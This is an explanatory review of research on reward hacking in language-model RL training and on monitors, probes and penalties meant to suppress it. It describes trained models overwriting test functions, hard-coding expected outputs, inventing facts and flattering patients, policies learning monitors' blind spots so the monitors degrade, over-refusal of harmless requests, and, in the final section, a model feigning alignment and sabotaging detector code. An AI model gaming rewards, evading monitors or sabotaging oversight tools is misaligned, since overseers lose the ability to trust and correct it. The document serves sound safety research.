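1. They collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF. A new reward network learns to pick out the one answer from the trained model among four from the original.
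2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features, splits the new network's reward into separate contributions.
3. The researchers supply about 100 to 500 examples of known hacking. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward on those examples, by an amount more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.
4. The flagged features add up to the hacking part of the reward, R<sub>hack</sub>, and the others make up the clean part, R<sub>clean</sub>.

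The model then trains again, with an adaptive multiplier, on

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{hack}}] \le \epsilon.$$

The cap ε is typically 10% to 20% of the original average of R<sub>hack</sub>.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known problems: a reward that departs from a known true reward, a preference for long answers, and excessive caution. For excessive caution, the method flagged 19 features, which the researchers grouped into stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The table compares several repairs. The column on long answers gives the rate of answers that were both longer and worse than the alternatives.

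| Training | True reward | Longer but worse | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 3.52 | 0.42 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 0.35 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Clean part minus a fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.16 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Clean part with a cap | 4.35 | 0.15 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The cap reduced refusals of harmless requests by more than half, and the model still refused harmful ones about as often as before. All four of these measures improved even though none was part of the training, so there is no sign that the policy gamed the cap. The adaptive multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty, and its main advantage is that nobody has to tune a weight. About four-fifths of the fixed penalty's gain in true reward came from no longer rewarding the flagged features.

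The cap has the same two weaknesses as the limit in Safe RLHF. It applies to an average, so a model meets a 10% cap if it hacks at full strength in one answer out of ten and not at all in the others. It also applies to an estimate. Beigi and colleagues say that the multiplier guarantees that hacking stays below the cap once training settles, but that guarantee can cover only the hacking that R<sub>hack</sub> measures. R<sub>hack</sub> detected hacked answers with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. The reconstructed reward also matched the real one imperfectly, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models.

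The method repairs a model only after the flawed training has taken place. It also needs those labelled examples of hacking, so it is of limited use against unanticipated kinds of hacking, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

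## Penalising reward hacks that a monitor detects

Beigi and colleagues capped the hacking part of a reward after a model had already learned to hack. A monitor can flag hacks earlier, while the model is still learning. Wong and colleagues used 670 training runs to test how well this works and how often the policy learns to get past the monitor. Their first account, a blog post called *Steering RL Training* (2025), covered one task. A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covered two, and the full study covers three. The findings changed between versions, most of all on whether to penalise flagged answers or drop them.

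### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in every run. The model answered without first writing out its reasoning. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly determined the order of the training data.

*Steering RL Training* mainly studies a programming task, in which the model solved medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. The model earned 3.0 if its code passed every test, plus 0.5 if the code compiled. But an answer could overwrite the function that ran the tests, so that a wrong solution earned the full 3.5. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training without a monitor, it hacked about 79% of the time.

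In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions. Each ended with a leading question that suggested an answer, and the suggestion was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient, so if it could find the correct answer, it always earned more by giving it.

The third task was to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward was the sum of scores for detail (the number of checkable claims), correctness (the share of those claims that Wikipedia supported) and writing quality. The loophole was that detail counted double, and the model exploited it by inventing facts.

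### Accurate monitors that failed

On the coding task, Wong and colleagues first tried subtracting 3.0 from the reward, as much as a correct solution adds, whenever a monitor flagged an answer. They tested two monitors. One was a probe trained to detect deception and flattery on examples unrelated to the programming problems. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole.

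Most training runs ended in hacking, even though the probe and the judge had both looked usable beforehand. On a stored set of answers to coding problems, the probe had an accuracy of 76% and an AUC of 0.84, and the judge had an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.82. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. The models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than the original.

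The monitors also became less accurate as the policy changed. In the first three runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges that had played no part in the training. Their accuracy fell almost as far:

| Judge | Used in training? | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | yes | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no | 33% |
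| GLM 5.1 | no | 30% |

The last three figures are imprecise because they come from only three runs (for GLM 5.1, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 48%). Even so, they suggest that a second measurement may not catch gaming. It helps only if it detects gaming that the first one misses, and one language model may be a poor check on another. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better instructions might avoid this shared weakness.

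For the probe, the researchers measured what they call representation drift by passing the same answers through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.24 lower on average after training, so the probe had become less likely to flag an answer even when the text was identical.

### Errors that a policy can learn

To test how much a monitor's overall accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues built two artificial monitors by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the true labels, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. Both stopped hacks and preserved performance at least as well as the real probe and judge, even where the real monitor had been more accurate before training.

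An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a monitor catches 90 of every 100 hacks, and that a hack earns a reward of 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. If the misses are random, every way of hacking earns the same average reward, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, so the policy can't earn more by hacking differently. Now suppose instead that the ten missed hacks are all of one kind, which the monitor never catches, and that it catches every other kind. The missed kind then always earns 3.5 and the others always earn 0.5, so training makes the missed kind more frequent. If it eventually replaces the rest, the unchanged monitor goes from catching 90% of hacks to catching none.

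Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is the same in the two cases because it counts errors without measuring whether they follow a pattern. A real detector's errors nearly always follow one. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges for robustness and for whether their errors cluster, as well as for accuracy.

The researchers also trained a probe on the actual hack, using answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. This probe did much better, with an AUC of 0.98. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as the penalty, the model didn't hack in any of them and the probe's scores didn't drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32, at least as much as the first probe's. These runs used easier problems, which reduce hacking on their own, so the result may slightly overstate the probe's effect.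 This method also requires letting the model hack first to collect the examples.

This probably explains why *Steering RL Training* reached a more optimistic conclusion about probes. The policy didn't learn to hack in any of the paper's three runs with a probe penalty, but that probe had also been trained on examples of the loophole.

### The break-even accuracy

Wong and colleagues explain the results for the artificial monitors by comparing what hacking and honest work pay. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earns an average of 0.8, as above. By the time hacking begins to spread, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. Without a monitor, an honest attempt would therefore earn

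$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 = 1.55$$

on average. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, which costs 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 and leaves about 1.25. Honest work pays better.

How accurate does a monitor have to be for that to hold? The paper does not give a figure, but simple arithmetic does. Let e be the share of answers, honest or not, that the monitor gets wrong. Hacking then earns 0.5 + 3e and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 3e. The two are equal when

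$$0.5 + 3e = 1.55 - 3e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = 0.175.$$

A monitor with random errors and a penalty of 3.0 must therefore be right at least 82.5% of the time before honesty pays. (The paper describes the false alarms as falling on correct attempts only, which doesn't reproduce its 1.25. On that reading an honest attempt earns about 1.45, and the break-even accuracy drops to 74%.)

The same calculation works for the real monitors, using the rates at which they flagged hacked and honest answers before training. The first row below comes from Wong and colleagues, and the payoffs in the other rows are calculated from their published error rates.

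| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Neither real monitor made hacking clearly worse than not hacking, even at the start of training. The probe missed half of all hacks, which made hacking the better choice by 0.71. The judge's accuracy was above 82.5%, but most of its errors were missed hacks, which left hacking and not hacking about equal. Much of the hacking may therefore have happened simply because the penalty was too small to deter it. The probe runs fit this explanation, since hacking was already dominant before the probe's scores began to drift.

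That can't be the full explanation, however. The 70% accurate monitor with random errors left hacking with an advantage of 0.75, a worse incentive than either real monitor gave, yet it performed at least as well as both. The obvious remaining difference is that a policy can learn the real monitors' errors but not random ones. The drop in the judge's accuracy during training is direct evidence that the policy learned its errors.

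The calculation also averages over all problems, while GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so hacking still earns more on average, even with the 90% accurate monitor. *Steering RL Training* reports that one of three runs with such a monitor went wrong in this way. It recommends making the penalty large enough that hacking earns less on average than the 0.5 that an honest failure earns. With 90% accuracy, the penalty must be above 3.33 (again by arithmetic).

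### How heavy to make the penalty

A heavier penalty makes a monitor's mistakes matter less to the comparison between hacking and honesty. If P is the size of the penalty and the model solves 35% of problems, the break-even accuracy for random errors is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{3.0 \times 0.65}{2P}.$$

Doubling the penalty to 6.0 lowers the accuracy the monitor needs from 82.5% to about 66%. Halving the penalty to 1.5 raises the required accuracy to 115%, which no monitor can meet, because a hack caught every time still earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, more than the 1.55 for honest work.

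Wong and colleagues tried all three penalty weights. The light penalties did not reduce hacking, and neither did monitors that rarely flagged anything. The model hacked despite the penalty, with no sign that it had first learned to avoid being flagged.

They measured the strength of each set-up by dividing the average penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps of training. They call this ratio monitor reward dominance. If penalties average 0.5 per answer and the other rewards average 1.0, the dominance is 0.5. It rises if the designer increases the penalty's weight, makes the monitor flag more answers, or replaces a yes-or-no penalty with one that grows with the monitor's score.

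Hacking was rarer in set-ups with higher dominance (correlation −0.65). With probes, higher dominance also went with more drift in the scores, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24, negative because drift lowers the scores). The evidence that a strong signal reduces hacking is therefore better than the evidence that it increases drift. The researchers could not study the trade-off properly for judges, because the judges flagged too little for dominance to rise above 0.15.

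At the strongest setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight. Nearly every answer therefore lost some reward, and at the start of training the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct solution. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that received little or no penalty.

As evidence that these runs hacked the monitor, Wong and colleagues point out that in runs that collapsed against a probe, the probe's scores had drifted by 0.62, far more than usual. But in the example they describe in detail, nearly all the answers the probe had been flagging were honest, so that model stopped attempting the task in response to false alarms. Such collapses were rare, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs, two of which involved a different reward for partly correct code.

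One run is harder to classify because the policy respected the constraint, but the penalty made the probe worse at detecting hacks, which would matter if hacking appeared later. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. The model never learned to hack, and by the end the probe correctly flagged almost nothing. When the researchers then tested the probe on stored examples of hacking, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before the run, a decline that nobody could have seen from the model's answers.

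### Penalties compared with screening

Under screening, a hack that the monitor misses still counts and earns its full 3.5. Screening therefore may not lead to less gaming than a penalty, even though an answer gains only the chance to count by moving from just above the threshold to just below it.

*Steering RL Training* found that penalties limited hacking more reliably than screening, which drops flagged answers from training. Across equal numbers of runs, hacking rose above 20% in one run with a penalty and four with screening. However, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems at the same monitor accuracy. When the monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening only wastes data, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid good work.

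These runs lasted 200 steps, with three seeds for each setting. The full study used 400 steps and ten seeds. In it, screening eliminated the drift in scores when the monitor was a probe, though some runs still hacked with answers that the probe would have misjudged from the start. Screening didn't help when the monitor was a judge.

Surprisingly, hacking still took over in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, which dropped every hack. They explain that the labels counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests, passed its own version of them and contained a wrong solution. An answer that overwrote the tests but contained a correct solution kept its reward, so the model continued to learn from answers that overwrote the tests and was never penalised for doing so. In the first post, a penalty based on the same labels kept hacking near zero, compared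 with 0.9% under screening.

Screening can also fail when the monitor removes too many answers. In one run from the first post, the monitor dropped more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed then made up a large part of what was left. In a hypothetical batch of 256 answers, ten missed hacks are 4% of the batch, but if the monitor drops 200 of the other answers, they are 18% of the remainder.

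The full study recommends screening for probes, with a threshold low enough to remove most near-hacks as well. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence on drift, but it does not mean that screening is generally safer, because screening only avoids teaching the behaviour, while a penalty discourages it.

### Better judges and easier problems

The choice of judge made a large difference, which the judges' accuracy on stored answers before training did not predict. GLM 5.1 was right 85.2% of the time and Qwen3 235B 85.7%, but the models trained with them as penalties solved 19.4% and 12.7% of problems respectively, compared with roughly 12% for the original model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking. Letting the judge reason before answering had no consistent effect, as Qwen3 235B did better with reasoning and GLM 5.1 did worse. The researchers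 tested only four judges and say that more are needed to confirm the pattern.

Lower thresholds also helped. The table gives the probe's results on stored coding answers at its three settings. For each setting, the researchers chose the threshold by the share of good examples it would wrongly flag in the probe's own validation data.

| Target for false alarms | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Accuracy |
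|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 67% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 40% | 70% |

The false alarm rate was well above target at the two lower thresholds because the validation data contained no coding problems of this kind. The lowest threshold was less accurate than the middle one, yet set-ups that caught more hacks suppressed hacking better. Accuracy weights a missed hack and a false alarm equally, but training reinforces the hacks that the monitor misses.

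Expected reward explains only part of this improvement. At the lowest threshold, hacking's advantage in expected reward is 0.50 instead of 0.71, so training should still have favoured hacking. Perhaps a hack that the monitor nearly always catches has little chance to spread while it is still rare. The calculation compares average rewards, and a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers may go a long time without receiving its average reward.

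The third improvement is to train on easier problems, which doesn't involve the monitor. Wong and colleagues made two easier sets of problems by mixing in ones that the model could already solve. The original model solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of the medium one and 49% of the easy one. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. With the easy set, hacking also began about 70 steps later, and the trained models solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Because the easy set might only have delayed hacking beyond the end of training, the researchers continued those runs from 400 steps to 800, but almost nothing changed.

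GRPO is a plausible reason, because it scores each answer against the others for the same problem. In a group of 16, a hack gains nothing from the comparison if the other 15 answers are correct, since it earns no more than they do, but it is the best answer if they all fail. With a monitor, the break-even accuracy also falls as the model solves more problems. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, the break-even accuracy is one minus half the share of problems the model solves, by the same arithmetic as before. That is 90% at the standard set's starting rate and about 75% at the easy set's.

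### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of for a penalty.

In the medical task, the first judge helped somewhat, but the first probe did not. After the changes, the share of answers that gave in to a patient's wrong suggestion was 22.4 percentage points lower with the probe than without any monitor, and 23.2 points lower with the judge. Both monitors reduced the share to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it.

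On stored answers, the probe caught 18% of the bad ones at its original threshold, and the first judge caught 14%, so gaming isn't needed to explain why these first monitors failed. At the new threshold, the probe caught 75% of the bad answers but also flagged 48% of the good ones. Penalising nearly half of all good answers would presumably do serious damage. Because the probe was used for screening instead, the main effect was that the model couldn't train on those answers.

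The results for biographies were more uneven. The table shows the average scores on test prompts, each between 0 and 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| First probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
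| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The researchers count a biography as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness is below 0.20. By that measure, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points, to zero. Compared with training without a monitor, detail fell from 0.96 to 0.40 and correctness rose from 0.11 to 0.32. But the penalty did not recover all the learning that the loophole had displaced. Most of the claims still lacked support from Wikipedia, and correctness stayed well below the 0.49 of the model trained without the loophole.

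The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of bad biographies in advance, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The lower threshold and the better judge were essential to the judge's success. For the probe, the easier prompts and the switch to screening slightly worsened the results, so the recommendations don't apply to every task.

In an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Wong and colleagues wrote that better designs cut hacking "from 70-100% to 0%". In the full study, they claim that hacking returned to pre-training levels in some cases, which fits better with the 9 points for the biography probe.

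In both tasks the researchers also used labelled examples of the hack to choose the probe's threshold, so the lower thresholds benefited from knowledge that a designer facing an unknown loophole would lack. The researchers suggest that such a designer could instead set the threshold from the false-alarm rate in the first 15 to 20 steps, before hacking emerges, but they didn't test this.

The experiments also favoured monitoring because each task had a single loophole, planted by the researchers, and a program or a set of scores could identify every hack. In ordinary training the hacks would be more varied, and often nobody could say for certain which answers were hacks. All the results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues expect that larger models might behave in more sophisticated ways and be harder to train probes for. The monitors may have been weaker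 than necessary, though, so better ones could improve the results. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance, and that a monitor is no substitute for closing the loopholes in the task.

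## Which code-cheating detectors kept working as a penalty

The judge and the first probe in those experiments became less accurate once a policy trained against them. *HACKTRACE*, a study of code-cheating detectors, used several detectors as penalties on the same programming task. One failed in the same way, but others still detected cheating after hundreds of steps.

The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It had up to three tries at each programming problem and saw the test results after each failed try. In one version of the task, it could rewrite the test file as well as its own solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, but the model could still cheat by writing a program that recognises the visible test cases and prints the expected answers. Each problem also had 12 hidden test cases.

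### Attempted and successful cheats

The researchers collected 173,561 runs and had GPT-5.4 label most of them. As a check, a human annotator labelled 305 runs, and 97.0% of those labels matched GPT-5.4's.

Each run received two labels. The first recorded whether the final code or tests contained a cheat. The second recorded whether the cheat worked, meaning the run passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. When the model could edit the tests, the training data contained 11,003 attempted cheats, of which only 294 worked. A detector trained on the second label therefore learns from 10,709 failed cheats that have the same label as runs without a cheat.

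Such detectors had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 for recognising attempts, and most did worse than chance. The same designs trained on attempts reached 0.95 or more. These figures compare only answers to the same problem, so a detector can't score well by recognising which problems invite cheating. With read-only tests, where nearly four in five attempts worked, the choice of label mattered much less.

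Labelling attempted cheats made most of the detectors worse at picking out the cheats that had worked. This hardly matters for a penalty, since training should discourage failed cheats too.

### The smallest penalty that can work

The main detector uses the internal states that the model already computes while writing code. It scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. The researchers compared it with a self-report probe. For this probe, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, filled in "Yes" as its answer, and read the model's internal states at that answer.

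Training used GRPO with eight attempts at one problem per step. The reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score, between 0 and 1. With a perfect detector, a cheat that passes earns 1 − λ, an honest pass earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. An honest pass beats a cheat at any positive λ, but the model can't solve many of the problems. On those it has to choose between cheating and failing, so λ must exceed 1.

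Real detectors need a somewhat larger λ. In the runs with λ = 1, the activation detector gave cheats an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05. Cheating then pays less than failing if

$$1 - 0.89\lambda < -0.05\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda > \frac{1}{0.84} \approx 1.19.$$

The self-report probe gave average scores of 0.67 and 0.13, which raises the minimum to about 1.85.

The table shows results for the activation detector on 60 problems that the policy did not train on, averaged over steps 20 to 120. Ranges cover two versions of the detector.

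| Training problems | λ | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | no penalty | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 2.4–3.0% | 28.7–31.5% |
| Correct tests | 10 | 1.5–4.7% | 28.7–30.8% |
| Some wrong tests | no penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Some wrong tests | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Some wrong tests | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Some wrong tests | 10 | 1.4–2.7% | 27.4–29.5% |

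(In a second table in the paper, which seems to count fewer runs, the cheating rate without a penalty is 93.4% instead of 85.1%.) The researchers tried the two lightest penalties only on the mixed set. Some problems in that set had a visible test with a deliberately wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass it.

The gain in honest passes also appears when solutions must pass the hidden tests as well as be labelled honest by GPT-5.4. The share of attempts that met both conditions rose from 3–6% to 16–17% when λ was 2 or 10.

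At λ = 0.5 the detector still worked, but the penalty was too small to stop the cheating. A cheat still earned a reward of about 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. When the researchers continued some of these runs to step 240, the detector's AUC on the policy's passing solutions was 1.00 to two decimal places, yet 94.8% of passing solutions on the held-out problems were cheats. The light penalties that Wong and colleagues tried failed in the same way.

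The rewards don't fully explain these results. At λ = 1, a cheat still earned about 0.11 and a failure −0.05, so the policy should have kept cheating. With the activation detector, cheating instead fell to zero by steps 260 to 360, when 21.3% of attempts were honest passes. With the self-report probe, half of the passing solutions were still cheats. By contrast, at λ = 0.5 the policy cheated less under the self-report probe (52.5%), even though that probe subtracted less from each cheat's reward. The researchers don't explain this.

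### Similar accuracy, different results

The researchers also tried detectors that read only the finished code. One used word statistics, and another used 22 features. Fifteen of those features describe changes to the test file, and seven describe the solution, such as how many of the visible tests' expected outputs it contains. The next table compares penalties with λ = 10 on problems with correct tests. The first column of figures gives each detector's AUC on stored passing solutions to read-only problems. The middle columns cover steps 140 to 240 on the held-out problems, and the last column gives each detector's AUC on the passing solutions the policy produced between steps 121 and 240.

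| Detector | AUC on stored solutions | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt | AUC on the policy's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.98 | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| Seven solution features | 0.98 | 4.7% | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| All 22 code features | 0.99 | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Activations | 0.99 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Self-report probe | 1.00 | 1.1% | 29.3% | 0.91 |

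The policy gamed the word-statistics penalty in the strict sense. The detector's AUC on the policy's passing solutions fell from 0.96 early in training to 0.14 between steps 121 and 240, so cheats usually scored lower than honest solutions and the penalty had begun to favour cheating. Of the 344 cheats among passing training solutions in those steps, 339 scored below 0.5. Cheating returned to 46% of passing training solutions, compared with 1.5% when the activation detector supplied the penalty. The researchers could detect the gaming with the activation detector, which had played no part in the word-statistics runs. When they applied it to the same cheats afterwards, it flagged 96% of them.

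The scores on stored solutions did not distinguish the failing detector from the ones that kept working. The failure also came late. Over the first 120 steps, only 4.7% of passing solutions on held-out problems were cheats, about the same as for one version of the activation detector, so a study that stopped there would have reported a success. Most of the later cheats came from a few runs, however, so their average rate is very uncertain.

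The detector with 22 code features worked surprisingly well. It needs no neural network, and the policy kept more honest passes under it than under the activation detector, with only slightly more cheating. Because the tests were read-only, the 15 features about test files never changed, so the penalty depended only on the other seven. Those seven probably kept working because a program that prints the expected answers to the visible tests generally has to contain those answers. A detector with only those seven features allowed 10.5% cheating in the first 120 steps, but the policy was probably not gaming it, because its AUC on the policy's solutions stayed at 0.98.

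### When the penalty falls on honest code

The first self-report probe failed in the opposite way. Its training labels came from an early round that mostly skipped code that failed the visible tests, which meant many unsuccessful attempts to cheat counted as honest. The researchers continued ten runs to step 360 with this probe and λ = 10, alongside ten with an activation detector trained on the same labels.

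| | Honest passes, step 120 | Honest passes, step 360 | Empty solutions, step 120 | Empty solutions, step 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation detector | 24.3% | 21.8% | 26% | 21% |
| First self-report probe | 18.5% | 2.2% | 41% | 90% |

Neither group cheated at step 360, but most policies trained against the self-report probe had stopped submitting code. This also happened in one of the ten runs trained against the activation detector, which ended with 98% empty solutions.

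This seems to have happened because the probe penalised honest work. Between steps 61 and 120, an honest passing solution lost an average of 1.99 points to the penalty and earned only 1 for passing. AUC doesn't measure this loss because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every honest solution scores 0.2 and every cheat scores 0.9, the AUC is a perfect 1, but at λ = 10 each honest solution loses 2 points.

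The weight λ therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If an empty answer earns a reward of about zero, an honest pass earns more only while λ is below 1 divided by the detector's average score for honest solutions. That limit is about 5 for the first self-report probe and about 200 for the activation detector, whose average score for honest solutions was 0.005. At λ = 2, the self-report probe's penalty cost honest solutions about 0.6 points, but passing was still worthwhile, and honest passes held at 27.0% over steps 140 to 240.

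After the researchers labelled the failed cheats and retrained the self-report probe, the collapse did not recur. Over steps 260 to 360, honest passes averaged 26.2% and cheating 0.5%. This is the paper's best evidence that labelling failed cheats matters for training as well as detection.

### Limits of the evidence

All the penalty results above come from one model and at most 360 steps. A small side experiment used another model, Qwen3.5-4B, on simpler problems with a self-report penalty. The model was cheating at the end of two of ten runs, compared with seven of ten without the penalty.

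The prompts also invited cheating. They included an instruction to pass the tests by any means necessary, and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs counted as success. When the researchers removed those sentences, cheating on read-only problems fell from about 22% of runs to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing the invitation made no such difference, and the model still cheated in 19.5% of runs. The invitation made the experiment a harder test of the penalty, which had to counteract the prompt. But it may also have made the cheats unusually easy to detect, because a model that has been told it may cheat has little reason to hide it.

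Nor did anyone search deliberately for ways past the detectors. The only pressure on them came from ordinary training.

### Training the detector against an adversary

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) added that kind of search in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They first trained a policy to exploit a fixed reward model while avoiding a detector, and kept updating the detector on the exploits the policy found. Then they froze the detector and used it to train an ordinary policy. The more likely the detector rated an answer to be an exploit, the more they reduced that answer's reward.

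The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column of figures shows the results of using the discovered exploits to retrain the reward model instead.

| | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | Retrained reward model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
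| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

The detector returned sycophancy and length almost to their levels before training, without reducing performance on the programming problems. Gaming of the tests fell by two-thirds but was still nearly five times as common as before training. Results were similar for two other models.

On a fixed set of high-reward answers, the detector missed 5.2% of the code exploits, but 18.4% of answers gamed the tests after training. The policy may have shifted towards exploits that the frozen detector misses. Or the detector may have caught many exploits but left cheating no worse than failing, since it can shrink a reward towards zero but can't make it negative. The paper doesn't report the detector's accuracy on the final policy's answers, which would help decide between these explanations.

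Beigi and colleagues' detector is frozen while the policy trains, so a policy can eventually get around it. They raise the same objection to a retrained reward model, which they call a one-time fix, and say their detector differs because it acts throughout training. They also argue that a detector hardened against a deliberate search for exploits should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. That is plausible for the kinds of exploit the search covered, but a detector trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to only 48.2%.

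### Does updating the detector end the regress?

If a penalty is another proxy, one response is to repeatedly find and fix its loopholes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues did this with reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). After two rounds, their search for answers that the reward models badly overrated no longer succeeded, and they stopped updating the models. Policies could then train against the repaired models three times as long before reward hacking appeared.

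The end of that search shows only that one method could find no more exploits. When Beigi and colleagues tested the same defence on Llama-3.1-8B, 36.4% of code answers still gamed the tests. They suggest the method misses some exploits because it looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, and both models can make the same mistake.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, updated the reward model over four rounds, using fresh labels for the current policy's answers. A larger reward model provided the labels instead of humans. Updating made overoptimisation much less severe in these small models. It tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every design they used.

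*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a monitor can't distinguish a clean training run from one with reward hacking if it sees only the prompts, answers, rewards and changes to the policy, and these are identical in both runs. Suppose every rewarded answer in the first run is correct, while some in the second are hacks that the reward wrongly accepts. The monitor must raise an alarm equally often in both runs. If it does so 30% of the time, it gives a false alarm in 30% of clean runs and misses the hacking in 70% of the others. Its false-alarm rate and miss rate always add up to 100%, as they would if it guessed at random.

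More data of the same kind therefore can't reveal a loophole that the reward also misses. An update helps only if it adds outside evidence about which answers are correct. Wolf and colleagues used the larger reward model's labels, and *HACKTRACE* used GPT-5.4's judgements and the hidden tests. Updating a detector moves the problem to these sources, which the policy may also learn to exploit.

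## A reward-hacking penalty in a laboratory's production training

The policies trained against a detector in the last two sections were all open models with at most 8 billion parameters. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came much closer to commercial practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used coding environments from its production training.

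### What the model learned besides hacking

The researchers started with a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in a prompt or by training it on documents that described those methods. They then trained the model on the coding tasks with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

The model also misbehaved in ways that the reward had never encouraged. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. It became misaligned on all six of the researchers' evaluations, acting against its developers' intentions well outside the coding tasks. In a baseline run with a penalty for reward hacking, the model did not become misaligned.

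In one test, the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A developer who lets such a model help build the next monitor may end up with a worse one.

### Whether the baseline gamed its penalty

The baseline is good evidence that penalising hacks can prevent this wider misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that the policy isn't gaming the penalty, because if the classifier flags few hacks after training, the policy may have stopped hacking or may have switched to hacks the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier correctly flags hacks in 1% of answers. The true rate is about 1.05% if it still catches 95% of all hacks, but 20% if the policy has switched to hacks of which it catches only 5%.

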